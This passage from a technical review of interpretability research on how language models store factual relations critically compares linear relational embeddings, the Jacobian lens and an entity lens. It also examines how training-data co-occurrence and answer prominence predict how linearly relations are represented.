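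Unlike the attribute lens, LRCs cannot recognise an object that is missing from the training data, because they need at least one training example for every object. LRCs also depend on the model having stored the fact in the subject's representation. Chanin and colleagues point out that GPT-J gives Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood. A correct answer may therefore be a guess from the surname, in which case the hidden state need not contain anything about the person's father.

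### The Jacobian lens

The attribute lens and the LRC both require someone to choose a relation first. The Jacobian lens removes this requirement. Its developers, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer ℓ, they compute one matrix,

J_ℓ = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

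where h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the final hidden state at the same position or a later one. The mean covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 pieces of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. To read a hidden state h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and pass the result through the decoder head. The top tokens are words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over many contexts.

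The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. An LRE uses the same kind of derivative as J_ℓ, but only for prompts that express one relation, and only from the subject's last token to the position where the model predicts the object. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how that prompt uses the concept, so they average over unrelated contexts to isolate the general tendency. An LRE depends on how the prompt uses the concept, because that distinguishes a question about a country's capital from one about its language.

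As an invented example, suppose the hidden state at "England" raises the score of "London" by 4 and the score of "English" by 1 in prompts about the capital, and does the reverse in prompts about the language. The LRE for each relation favors the right answer. A Jacobian averaged equally over both kinds of prompt raises each score by 2.5, so it shows that both words are associated with England but not which is the capital and which is the language.

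The Jacobian lens also has no constant term. Rohweder and colleagues list this among its main differences from an LRE, along with its use of many prompts and output positions. Without a constant, nothing pushes the result towards instruments or cities in general, so the top tokens depend on the hidden state alone. The missing constant is a disadvantage for predicting answers, as it was when GPT-J's LREs were used without theirs.

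Both methods are limited when a concept takes several tokens. The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so in its basic form it cannot identify such a concept. Similarly, an LRE predicts only the first token of "University of Oxford".

### Reading the model's intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on questions that require an unstated intermediate step. In one, the intermediate step is "Mars" and the answer is "red". From earlier to later layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in layers less than 58 per cent of the way through the model. The tuned lens gave "red" as its top token from 38 per cent of the way through, so the intermediate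 step never came first.

The tuned lens does this because it is trained to match the model's final output. It matched that output best of the three lenses, and the Jacobian lens matched it worst. But in all three models tested, swapping one intermediate step for another changed the model's answer more often along the Jacobian lens's directions than along those of the other two. As with LRCs in GPT-J, directions taken from the model's derivatives were better for changing its answers, although trained directions predicted those answers at least as well.

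The tuned lens also shows how a constant term can mislead. In the early layers of Claude, its matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant term. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens was ignoring the input at these layers. An attribute lens whose slope factor is too low would have the same fault.

### One direction, several relations

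The Jacobian lens's directions are not specific to a relation, so researchers can test whether the same direction serves several relations. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the lens's direction for "France" with its direction for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. They made the same change in each prompt, at every position and over a range of middle layers, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

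They repeated this with 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer became the model's top prediction in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens's reading.

An LRE edit is meant to change one attribute, such as the instrument that Miles Davis plays. This swap instead changes which country the model treats as the subject, and the rest of the model then supplies the attribute. The swap works for several relations, which fits the finding in OLMo-3-7B that a map for capital cities still works fairly well with the subject term for largest cities. In both cases, different relations seem to use the same information about a subject.

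It is less clear whether the Jacobian lens's directions are involved in the one-step questions that LREs describe. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each position in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. In its summary of the research, Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve these directions.

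Results on factual recall varied, however. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer to a trivia question itself, fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. To avoid simply deleting the answer, the researchers left in place the directions of the model's ten most likely output tokens, so the answer's own direction may have remained in one-step questions. We can't tell from this experiment whether an LRE reads the same directions as the Jacobian lens.

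A direct test would estimate both matrices in one open model, keep the LRE's constant term, and replace its matrix with J_ℓ. If the map still gave the right capital for most countries, the relation-specific matrix would add little. Rohweder and colleagues tried an intermediate case in OLMo-3-7B, a neutral-prompt subject term they call the entity lens. It gave fewer correct capitals than the relation's own subject term. The Jacobian lens averages over far more varied text, so its matrix would probably do worse.

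## How often subject and object appear together in the training data

Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that LREs tend to work best on relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in a model's training text. They counted how often each pair, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", appears together and compared the counts with the success rate of LRE edits. The finding may partly explain why a single map works for capital cities but fails for chief executives. It is less clear whether frequency itself makes a relation linear.

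### Counting pairs in two trillion tokens

A study like this requires the full training data, which few developers publish. Merullo and colleagues used three models with open data: OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, trained on Dolma, and GPT-J, trained on the Pile. OLMo's developers also release checkpoints, copies of the model from different stages of training, and tools for reconstructing which text the model processed at each stage. Merullo and colleagues tested eight checkpoints, the first after 41 billion tokens and the last after about 2 trillion.

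The researchers counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the fixed-length block of text that a model processes at one time. A long document can fill several blocks, and if "Miles Davis" falls in one block and "trumpet" in the next, the model processes them separately. Searching Dolma for about 10,000 names took roughly a day on 900 processors. The researchers could not reconstruct GPT-J's blocks, so they used an existing index that counts pairs within whole documents. On OLMo's data, the two methods agreed closely, though the document counts were slightly higher.

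Either count is only a proxy for how often the training data states the relation, because a passage can mention Miles Davis and a trumpet without stating that he plays it. Merullo and colleagues rely on a 2018 study by Elsahar and colleagues, which found the proxy fairly accurate for factual relations.

The researchers started with 25 factual relations from the 2023 dataset and dropped the one linking landmarks to continents, because 74 per cent of its answers are Antarctica. For each of the other 24, they computed Jacobians at eight subjects, each in a prompt with five completed examples. Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, they chose a separate slope factor for each relation. This choice affects only faithfulness, not causality, which was their main measure. They also allowed examples that the model answers wrongly, so that they could use the same eight at every checkpoint, including early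 ones where the model gets few facts right.

### Correlations and thresholds

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, measured on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and of the object alone (0.59). This makes sense because a country's name can appear thousands of times without any mention of its currency.

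For eight commonsense relations, the correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.42. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the counts are less meaningful for these relations. For example, one fact links the task "researching history" to "historian", but a text can explain what a historian does without using that exact phrase.

The researchers also looked for a count above which relations are almost perfectly linear, which they defined as a mean causality above 0.9.

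| Model | Average co-occurrences per fact |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

These thresholds come from the paper's results; its abstract swaps the figures for GPT-J and OLMo-7B. The two OLMo models are the best comparison, because both were trained on Dolma and the researchers counted the pairs in the same way. The smaller model's co-occurrence threshold was more than twice as high, although Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

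Relations below the threshold can still be partly linear. In OLMo-7B, stars and their constellations co-occur about 21 times on average, yet 44 per cent of edits succeed. The paper's conclusion that frequencies below a threshold "will not yield LREs" is therefore too strong. Its abstract makes the weaker claim that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold.

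The thresholds are also averages over all the facts in a relation, so a few very common pairs can raise them. If one pair out of 20 appears 40,000 times and the rest never appear, the average is 2,000, but the model could not have learned the other 19 facts from passages that mention both subject and object.

### What the checkpoints show about timing

Checkpoints saved during training help show whether linearity depends on the number of co-occurrences or on the total amount of training, which a finished model alone could not show. Suppose the subjects and objects of one relation's facts co-occur 2,000 times on average within the first 41 billion tokens, while another relation takes all 2 trillion tokens to reach that average. If the pairs are spread evenly through the text, the more common relation will average about 100,000 co-occurrences by the end.

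Merullo and colleagues found that relations above the threshold had high causality at every checkpoint, including the earliest. A model can therefore represent a relation linearly without being highly capable overall. However, the same 24 relations were tested at all eight checkpoints, so these are not eight independent tests. Relations that pass the threshold early may also be easier for other reasons.

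Linear structure might also not last if the facts stopped appearing. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which knowledge of injected facts built up in small steps and decayed unless the facts came up again. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a version of Wikipedia with labels for the people, places and other entities mentioned in each passage. Their models both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. In ordinary training, a common pair keeps reappearing, so the OLMo checkpoints cannot show what effect 2,000 early co-occurrences would have without later ones.

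Linear structure sometimes appeared before the model could answer most questions correctly. For foods and their countries of origin, causality reached 65 per cent while accuracy with five examples was 42 per cent. The model may learn to decode a country from a food's representation before it has associated most foods with the right country. The gap closed as training continued.

### Estimating frequency from the map

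Because linearity rises with frequency, measuring an LRE might reveal how often a name appeared in a model's training data, even when only the developer can inspect that data. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this could help establish, for example, whether the training data included Java code.

The researchers tested the idea with a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. For each fact, the forest received the LRE's faithfulness and causality, the probability that the map gives the right answer, and the model's own probability and accuracy. They trained the forest on 23 of the 24 relations and tested it on the other, repeating this for every relation with four random seeds. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count, so for a name that appears 10,000 times, any estimate from 1,000 to 100,000 counted.

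In OLMo-7B, the forest estimated object frequencies correctly about 70 per cent of the time. Without the LRE measurements, it did little better than guessing the average count. The mean error, converted from the logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 8 with the LRE measurements and about 67 without them. Hard causality, the stricter version of the causality score, was the most useful measurement. Shuffling its values reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for the faithfulness measurements.

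The forest had much less success with co-occurrences. It was more accurate than always guessing the average, but the difference was within one standard deviation.

A harder test is to train the forest on one model and apply it to a second, adjusting for how much text each model processed. The table shows the share of estimates about the second model's training data that were within a factor of ten of the true value. Each column names the second model.

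| Information used | Objects, GPT-J | Objects, OLMo-7B | Pairs, GPT-J | Pairs, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRE measurements | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Model's probabilities and accuracy | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Average count only | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The method transfers well from OLMo-7B to GPT-J, especially for objects. From GPT-J to OLMo-7B, it hardly improves on guessing the average. For subject-object pairs in OLMo-7B, guessing the average is right about two thirds of the time because most counts are close together.

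Individual estimates vary greatly in accuracy. From the fact that Menangle Park is in Australia, the forest estimated that "Australia" appears 2,986,989 times in GPT-J's training data, and the true count is 3,582,602. A poster on the same research, *Linear structure of relations forms in LMs’ hidden representations* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), gives an estimate of 575 for Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who appears 1,603 times. For the constellation Boötes, the estimate was 974,550, but the true count was 2,817.

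The estimate can also depend heavily on the subject. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The forest estimated 5,826 from the fact that she is Prince William's mother, and 131 from the fact that she is Prince Harry's, so an estimate from a single fact is unreliable. Combining estimates from many subjects might help, though not for an object with only one or two subjects. Merullo and colleagues caution against strong conclusions about models they did not test.

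### The correlations in OLMo-3-7B

In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues compared the faithfulness of their 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B with frequencies in its training data. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Frequency measure | Correlation with faithfulness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| Subject and object together | 0.46 | 0.015 |
| Share of the subject's documents that contain the object | 0.45 | 0.017 |
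| Share of the object's documents that contain the subject | −0.41 | 0.028 |
| Subject | 0.14 | 0.484 |

The negative correlation may reflect relations like "father". If a little-known man appears in text mainly because of his famous child, a large share of the documents that name him also name the child. The faithfulness scores for the father and mother relations are among the lowest.

Rohweder and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. They did not adjust the p-values for testing several measures, and some relations share subjects or objects, so the 28 relations are not fully independent.

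Both studies found that relations are more linear when their subjects and objects co-occur more often. They differ on whether co-occurrence or object frequency predicts linearity better, but with only 28 relations, the difference between correlations of 0.57 and 0.46 means little. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval around 0.46 runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. Both correlations are lower than the 0.74 that Rohweder and colleagues found for their measure of how prominent the answer is in the subject's representation.

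The correlation with co-occurrence may be lower than in the 2025 study because Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness rather than causality. Common answers can inflate faithfulness more easily than causality, which could also make object frequency look more important. However, they found almost no relationship (−0.11) between faithfulness and the probability the model assigns to the answer's first token in general, so a preference for common tokens is probably not the whole explanation.

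They also counted pairs anywhere in a document, even when the names were many pages apart. Their search matched only the exact names in the dataset. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that writers may also call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". An exact search for "Buffalo Bills" misses these mentions, while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. Such errors add noise to the counts and would usually weaken a correlation.

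The influence of a few very common pairs seems to matter less. Averaging the logarithms of the counts, which reduces that influence, lowered the correlation from 0.46 to 0.42.

### Cause, proxy or both

How linearly a model represents a relation cannot affect how often subject and object appear together in the training data, because the text exists before the model does. But a third factor could affect both. For instance, people write about countries more than about most companies, and relations between countries and their cities might be easier to represent linearly for unrelated reasons. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require training new models on altered data, which they considered too expensive.

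How often a fact appears in the training data affects how well a model learns it. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers inserted invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports a similar experiment with inserted biographies. When these were mixed with natural text, models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall improved mainly between about 10 and 100 exposures. Because the researchers controlled the number of exposures, these experiments are much better evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

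The LRE thresholds of roughly 1,100 to 4,400 co-occurrences are above the point where accuracy levelled off in these experiments. So a relation may become almost fully linear only after the model has learned its facts well. The comparison is rough, because many co-occurrences aren't statements of the fact, and the models and tests differ.

In OLMo-7B, causality correlates more strongly with subject-object co-occurrence (0.82) than with accuracy (0.74), which suggests that frequency doesn't matter only because it makes answers more accurate. Constellations are the clearest exception to the link between causality and accuracy, since the model usually names them correctly but their causality is low. A few exposures may be enough for a correct answer but not for a representation that a single map can decode. However, accuracy is a coarse measure of learning because it cannot rise above 100 per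 cent, while further exposures may still strengthen the association between a subject and its object.

Linearity could also make facts easier to learn. Lu and colleagues found that models were more accurate on more linear relations, excluding questions the models refused to answer. They speculate that a shared linear structure lets a model learn a fact from fewer occurrences. They did not measure how often each relation appeared in the training data and list this as a possible confound. Frequent facts could help a model form a linear map for a relation, which could then make rarer facts easier to learn.

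A high count may also reflect variety, because common pairs are likely to appear in more varied sentences. The counts therefore can't distinguish the effect of repetition from that of variety. *Facts in Stats* describes earlier experiments in which models could recall a fact in answer to questions only if the training text had expressed it in several ways. Merullo and colleagues suspect that how a text presents a fact has little effect on LREs, but they did not test this. Gottesman and colleagues found that presentation does affect learning, since their models learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly.

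Theory gives some reason to expect linear structure. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues use a simplified model of language to show that next-word prediction and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, together favor linear representations of concepts. According to Merullo and colleagues, the theory also implies that linearity is especially strong when the relative frequencies of subjects and objects meet a certain condition. The theory does not predict the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues measured.

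Rohweder and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of frequency with a test on countries in OLMo-3-7B, which kept the relation fixed. The map did worse on countries that appear less often in text, but the groups of countries are small and differ in ways other than frequency.

A better test would insert invented facts for one relation into a model's training text, with some pairs appearing 20 times, others 200 and others 2,000, and estimate a separate LRE for each group. Assigning pairs to the groups at random would remove systematic differences between their subjects, and varying the wording in half of each group would separate the effect of repetition from that of varied wording. The experiments at 360 million parameters suggest that this test is feasible in small models, although the high threshold for OLMo-1B means a small model might need well over 2,000 exposures.

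## How prominent the answer is in the subject's representation

Rohweder and colleagues argue that linearity depends less on the relation than on what the model already associates with the subject. On this view, the map for capital cities works because a country's hidden state already raises the score of its capital, whatever the question. A company's hidden state does little to raise its chief executive's score, so the map for chief executives fails.

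*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) had already tried to predict how well a model would answer questions about an entity such as Napoleon. The prediction used only the model's processing of the name. Rohweder and colleagues study the narrower question of how strongly the name evokes one particular answer.

### The entity lens

Their tool, the entity lens, is an LRE that uses no objects and no examples of the relation. They replace the prompt about capitals or instruments with "… is known for", which suits almost any named entity. To read the hidden state for Russia, they put eight other countries into this prompt and, for each one, compute the Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to the hidden state at the end of the country's name. They multiply Russia's hidden state by each Jacobian, average the results and decode the average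 into a ranking of tokens. In OLMo-3-7B they always read the subject after layer 17.

There are two versions. If sₑ is the hidden state for the entity and sᵢ and Jᵢ are the hidden state and Jacobian for reference i, then

plain lens = mean of Jᵢsₑ

contrastive lens = mean of Jᵢ(sₑ − sᵢ)

Like the Jacobian lens, the contrastive version has no constant. It is the rescaled LRE formula without its average output, F(sᵢ), so the slope factor can't change the ranking and there is nothing to tune. The researchers also tried keeping the constant, choosing a slope factor on 15 relations and testing it on 13 others. This beat the simpler lens in only 1 per cent of 2,000 random splits.

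The subtraction is meant to remove what all countries share. For Russia, it should lower "Europe" and leave "vodka" and "Kremlin". But it also removes the right answer when the references share it. Rohweder and colleagues showed this with 61 people whose native language is French. With eight non-French references, the contrastive lens gave "French" a median rank of 47. With eight French references, the rank fell to 665. The plain lens gave ranks of 64 and 55.

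For 23 people with other native languages, the French references worked best, giving the model's answer a median rank of about 6, compared with about 93 for the non-French references. The researchers prefer the plain lens because no set of references is neutral for every relation, but their main result uses the contrastive lens.

To score a relation, they look up how highly the lens ranks the model's own answer for each subject:

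score = −median of log₁₀(rank)

If the answers for three subjects rank 1st, 10th and 1,000th, the logarithms are 0, 1 and 3, so the score is −1. A higher score means a more prominent answer.

The score depends on the relation more than the lens does, because one must first ask the model the question, with eight completed examples in the prompt, to know which token to look up. Rohweder and colleagues' claim to predict faithfulness "without using the relation at all" is therefore too strong, though they do avoid fitting anything to the relation.

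### Results in OLMo-3-7B

Over 28 relations, the contrastive score has a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness. Three obvious confounds do not explain it.

The first alternative explanation is that a relation is easier when many subjects share an answer. The average number of subjects per object ranges from 1 to 189, and it correlates at 0.36 with faithfulness but only 0.09 with the lens score. Controlling for it raises the main correlation to 0.76. Common words might also be easy for both methods, so the researchers measured how probable each answer token is after ten generic openings. Controlling for this probability also gives 0.76, and controlling for both gives 0.78. Finally, 11 of the relations are about people, but the correlation stays between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject is left out.

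These controls do not cover how often subject and object appear together in the training data, which Merullo and colleagues linked to linearity. Frequent co-occurrence might increase linearity by making the answer more prominent, or it might increase prominence and linearity separately.

The lens and the LRE could also share errors, because both depend on Jacobians of the same network. To check for this, Rohweder and colleagues had the model write 90 tokens after "… is best known for" and another 90 after "Here are some facts about …. First,". They recorded how often a distinctive word from the true object appeared in either text. The table shows this rate for 14 relations, beside the median rank implied by the lens score.

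| Relation | Median rank of the answer | Object appears in free text | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 3 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Largest city of a country | 6 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Capital city of a country | 7 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Professional sport | 17 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Country of a landmark | 49 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Company that makes a product | 76 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Occupation of a person | 550 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
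| Constellation of a star | 3,200 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Father of a person | 5,100 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Archnemesis of a superhero | 7,900 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Mother of a person | 15,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Headquarters of a company | 17,000 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| University a person attended | 24,000 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Currency of a country | 31,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The share in free text has a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens puts the true object in its top five, which supports the lens as a measure of prominence. A more direct comparison from the table's data, which does not use the lens, gives a rank correlation of about 0.70 between the share in free text and faithfulness. This figure is rough because there are only 14 relations, but it makes a shared error in the Jacobians an unlikely explanation for the main result.

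The lens is better at sorting relations into two groups than at ordering them. In 16 of the 28 relations, the median rank of the answer is 550 or better, and average faithfulness is 0.84. In the other 12, the median rank is about 2,800 or worse, and average faithfulness is 0.41. Within the two groups, the rank correlations between the published scores and faithfulness are only about 0.37 and 0.24. Correlations tend to be weaker in small groups with a narrow range of scores, so this doesn't refute the main result, but it limits what the lens can predict about any one relation.

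### Same subjects, different relations

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that "variation across relations largely reflects the entities they concern", but their own scores contradict this. If it were true, faithfulness should be similar for relations about the same type of entity, but it differs widely between capital cities and currencies, which are both facts about countries, and between sports and fathers, which are both facts about people.

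The evidence fits a weaker claim that faithfulness depends on how strongly a subject evokes the answer to that particular question. In a country's hidden state, its capital ranks around 7th and its currency around 31,000th. These ranks depend on both countries and the relation, and they don't explain why the model makes capitals so much more prominent than currencies.

### How many answers are possible

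Hernandez and colleagues suggested in 2023 that maps fail when a relation has too many possible answers. To see whether the number of possible answers helps explain faithfulness beyond what prominence explains, Rohweder and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting faithfulness from the lens score and looked at the relations furthest from it.

Faithfulness exceeded the prediction by 0.29 for the gender of a first name, 0.26 for universities and 0.24 for the continents of landmarks. The proposed explanation is that a map can succeed by elimination when there are few possible answers. For example, people aren't known for the gender of their name, but the map only has to pick one of two words. Faithfulness fell short of the prediction by 0.38 for fathers, 0.30 for mothers and 0.26 for chief executives, and these relations each have hundreds of possible answers. Across relations, the gap between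 actual and predicted faithfulness has a rank correlation of 0.60 with the number of subjects per object.

The answers for fathers, mothers and chief executives are not prominent, although the researchers' description of these relations as unfaithful despite the lens could suggest that they are. The median rank for chief executives is about 32,000, the worst of all 28 relations. Low prominence therefore predicts low faithfulness for these relations, and the number of answers is needed only to explain why the scores are close to zero instead of around 0.3 or 0.4.

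The number of subjects per object is also a poor measure of how many answers a map must tell apart. Universities have 1.3 subjects per object and chief executives have 1.0, yet the two relations lie on opposite sides of the line. This is probably because the model's top token is "University" for most people, so the map has to distinguish far fewer first tokens than there are universities. Capital cities also have one subject per object, and their map works well, so having a separate answer for every subject does not prevent a good map when the answer is prominent.

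The first-names example depends on the scoring rule. In the main comparison, the researchers accept any token that fits the gender, which ranks this relation fourth of 28 by prominence and about twentieth by faithfulness. That would put it well below the line rather than above it. When they measured the distances, they used the model's literal answer instead. The looser rule probably lowers the main correlation rather than inflating it, but the relation is weak evidence for success by elimination.

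### Other models and prompts

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the comparison in six more models. The table shows rank correlations with faithfulness, including those for the logit lens, which decodes the subject's hidden state directly.

| Model | Contrastive lens | Plain lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
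| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The correlation is positive in every model and highest in OLMo-3-7B, which the researchers studied most closely. The differences between the two versions of the lens are too small to favor either.

The logit lens does better than the entity lens on Qwen3-8B, slightly better on GPT-J and about as well on Mistral 7B. This weakens the case for the entity lens as a tool, since the logit lens needs no Jacobians, references or neutral prompt, though the entity lens is more consistent across models. The results don't weaken the claim about prominence, because the logit lens also reads the subject without the relation.

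An older measure, the attribute rate, does not predict higher faithfulness. It counts how many of the top 50 tokens from the logit lens match words that Wikipedia associates with the subject. Its correlation with faithfulness is −0.40 in OLMo-3-7B, −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and between −0.22 and 0.01 in the other models. So a hidden state that encodes many of the subject's attributes is not enough for a good map, and if prominence matters, it must be the prominence of the right answer.

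The contrastive lens's correlation also depends heavily on the neutral prompt. On Qwen3-8B, it was only 0.34 when the prompt was the original "… is known for". Adding a line break before the subject raised it to 0.66, and starting the prompt with "Entity:" raised it to 0.73.

The results for all eight prompts suggest that the correlation depends more on whether anything precedes the subject than on the wording. The four prompts that begin with the subject give correlations from 0.24 to 0.43, and the four with something before it give 0.66 to 0.73. The researchers had noticed unusually large hidden states at the first position of the text, which is where the subject representation comes from when a prompt begins with a one-token name such as "France". They used the line break for four of the seven models, including GPT-J. This is a reasonable fix, but they tried the alternatives after seeing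 a low correlation, so the higher figures for Qwen3-8B are somewhat optimistic.

### Individual facts

If the answer's prominence determines whether a map works, it should also matter within a relation. For example, the capital-city map should work best for countries whose representations make the capital most prominent. Rohweder and colleagues tested this by comparing, for each subject, how highly the lens and the LRE rank the model's answer. The correlations range from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of only 0.24.

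The correlations are lowest for universities (−0.40), occupations (−0.39) and instruments (−0.04). The researchers attribute this to the dataset, in which some names suggest a different person and some first tokens, such as "University", are uninformative. Both problems are real, but the researchers did not recalculate the correlations without the affected subjects, so it's unclear how much these problems explain. Low correlations are also to be expected when a map is right for 95 per cent of athletes, because almost every answer then has the same rank, leaving little variation in rank for prominence to predict.

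This is still the weakest part of the case. A correlation across relations can arise because prominent answers differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as being places instead of people. The link is weak when subjects are compared within one relation, which removes most of those differences.

Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that an LRE uses what the lens reads. Their recombination experiment comes closest to a causal test. In it, the plain lens replaced an LRE's subject term well for sports but only partly for cities.

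### A theory in which every relation is linear

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives a reason why a subject's representation might hold its answers in a form that a matrix can extract. Its theory covers a one-layer transformer that learns R relations for N subjects. Each relation randomly pairs every subject with a different answer, so no fact helps to predict another, and the model must memorise all N × R facts.

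Earlier theories gave subjects unrelated vectors and stored the facts in the network's weights, much like a lookup table. The new theory stores them in the subject vectors. Each answer has a code made of 6 log₂N entries, each 1 or −1, and a subject's vector consists of its R answer codes placed side by side. The relation's vector contains only its number, j. Attention adds the two vectors, and a small multi-layer perceptron then computes, for each block v in position ℓ,

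[v − 2|j − ℓ|]₊ − [−v − 2|j − ℓ|]₊

where [ ]₊ replaces negative entries with zero. For the requested relation, ℓ = j and the result is v itself. For every other relation, the formula subtracts at least 2 from entries that are at most 1, so both parts are zero. Adding up the blocks leaves only the code for the right answer.

Suppose the block for Miles Davis's instrument is (1, −1, 1), the block for his birthplace is (−1, −1, 1), and "instrument" is relation 1. The first block gives (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1), the code for "trumpet". The second block gives (0, 0, 0).

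This construction predicts a strictly linear readout, which is a stronger condition than an affine one. The only non-linear step is choosing a block of the subject's vector. Once the relation is fixed, the output is a copy of that block, so W is the matrix that copies it and b is zero. The Jacobian equals W at every subject, because the other blocks are still zeroed out after small changes to them. An LRE would therefore have a faithfulness of 1 without any slope factor.

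The construction needs 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions, or 1,153 for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Every subject has its own answer in every relation, as with "chief executive", yet the relations are perfectly linear. A large set of answers therefore doesn't, in principle, prevent a relation from being linear. But the theory cannot explain why only some relations in real models are linear, because it predicts that all of them are. It also doesn't account for differences in prominence, since every block has the same size.

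To test whether training produces the kind of network proved to exist, the researchers trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall when the subject vectors could change during training, compared with 512 when they stayed at their random starting values. A linear map for each relation recovered the answers for unseen subjects almost perfectly from the trained vectors, but no better than chance from the random ones.

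The researchers then froze a trained network, drew a new set of random facts and used the linear maps to calculate subject vectors encoding them. The frozen network answered many questions about the new facts, so it had learned to select from a subject's vector rather than to store particular facts. Edits computed with a low-rank inverse, as for LREs, also changed the answer for one relation while mostly preserving the others.

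Why training produces this arrangement is an open question. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that the arrangement appears even where a lookup table would be easier to find and just as compact.

Errors in models with too few dimensions suggest a possible link to prominence. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, a model was right 59 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of its errors were answers to a different question about the same subject. The blocks had to share space and interfered with one another. If some answers were stored more strongly, interference would probably affect the weaker ones most. This is speculative because the theory leaves out differences in frequency. Faithfulness in GPT-J is also measured only on facts that the model gets right, so interference would have to make the affine map fail while the model still answered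 correctly.

The evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. Besides the test reported earlier, the researchers trained affine maps in five models on facts about several kinds of entity. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct token averaged 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Facts about people were already partly readable from the first-layer input, with a score of 0.44, but the higher score deeper in the models fits the idea that enrichment builds the theorized structure in the subject vectors.

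A smaller experiment suggests one reason why real models fall short of the theory. The researchers trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences stating real facts, until it correctly completed 99.4 per cent of a large sample. Linear maps from the model's input vectors recovered only 71 per cent of the answers for unseen subjects. The maps recovered more than 97 per cent in a similar model that gave every person, place or company a single token. Splitting names into several tokens may therefore make facts harder to read linearly, even when the model has memorised them.

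## What operators for different relations have in common

If a matrix can extract many attributes from a subject's representation, the maps for different relations may partly overlap. In OLMo-3-7B, for example, the capital-city map still worked fairly well with the subject term for largest cities. In 2025, Christ and colleagues compared the maps for dozens of relations in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B to look for such overlap. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X", rather than distinct relations.

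### Applying one relation's map to another's subjects

Their method, cross-evaluation, tests each map on subjects it was not meant for. Suppose we have a map that gives the country a city is in. We take the hidden state for "sushi", which belongs to a different relation (the country a food comes from), apply the city map, and pass the result through the decoder head. If the top token is "Japan", the city map has given the right answer for a food. We then repeat this for every food and record the share of correct answers:

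F(j, l) = share of relation l's subjects for which the map for relation j gives the correct object

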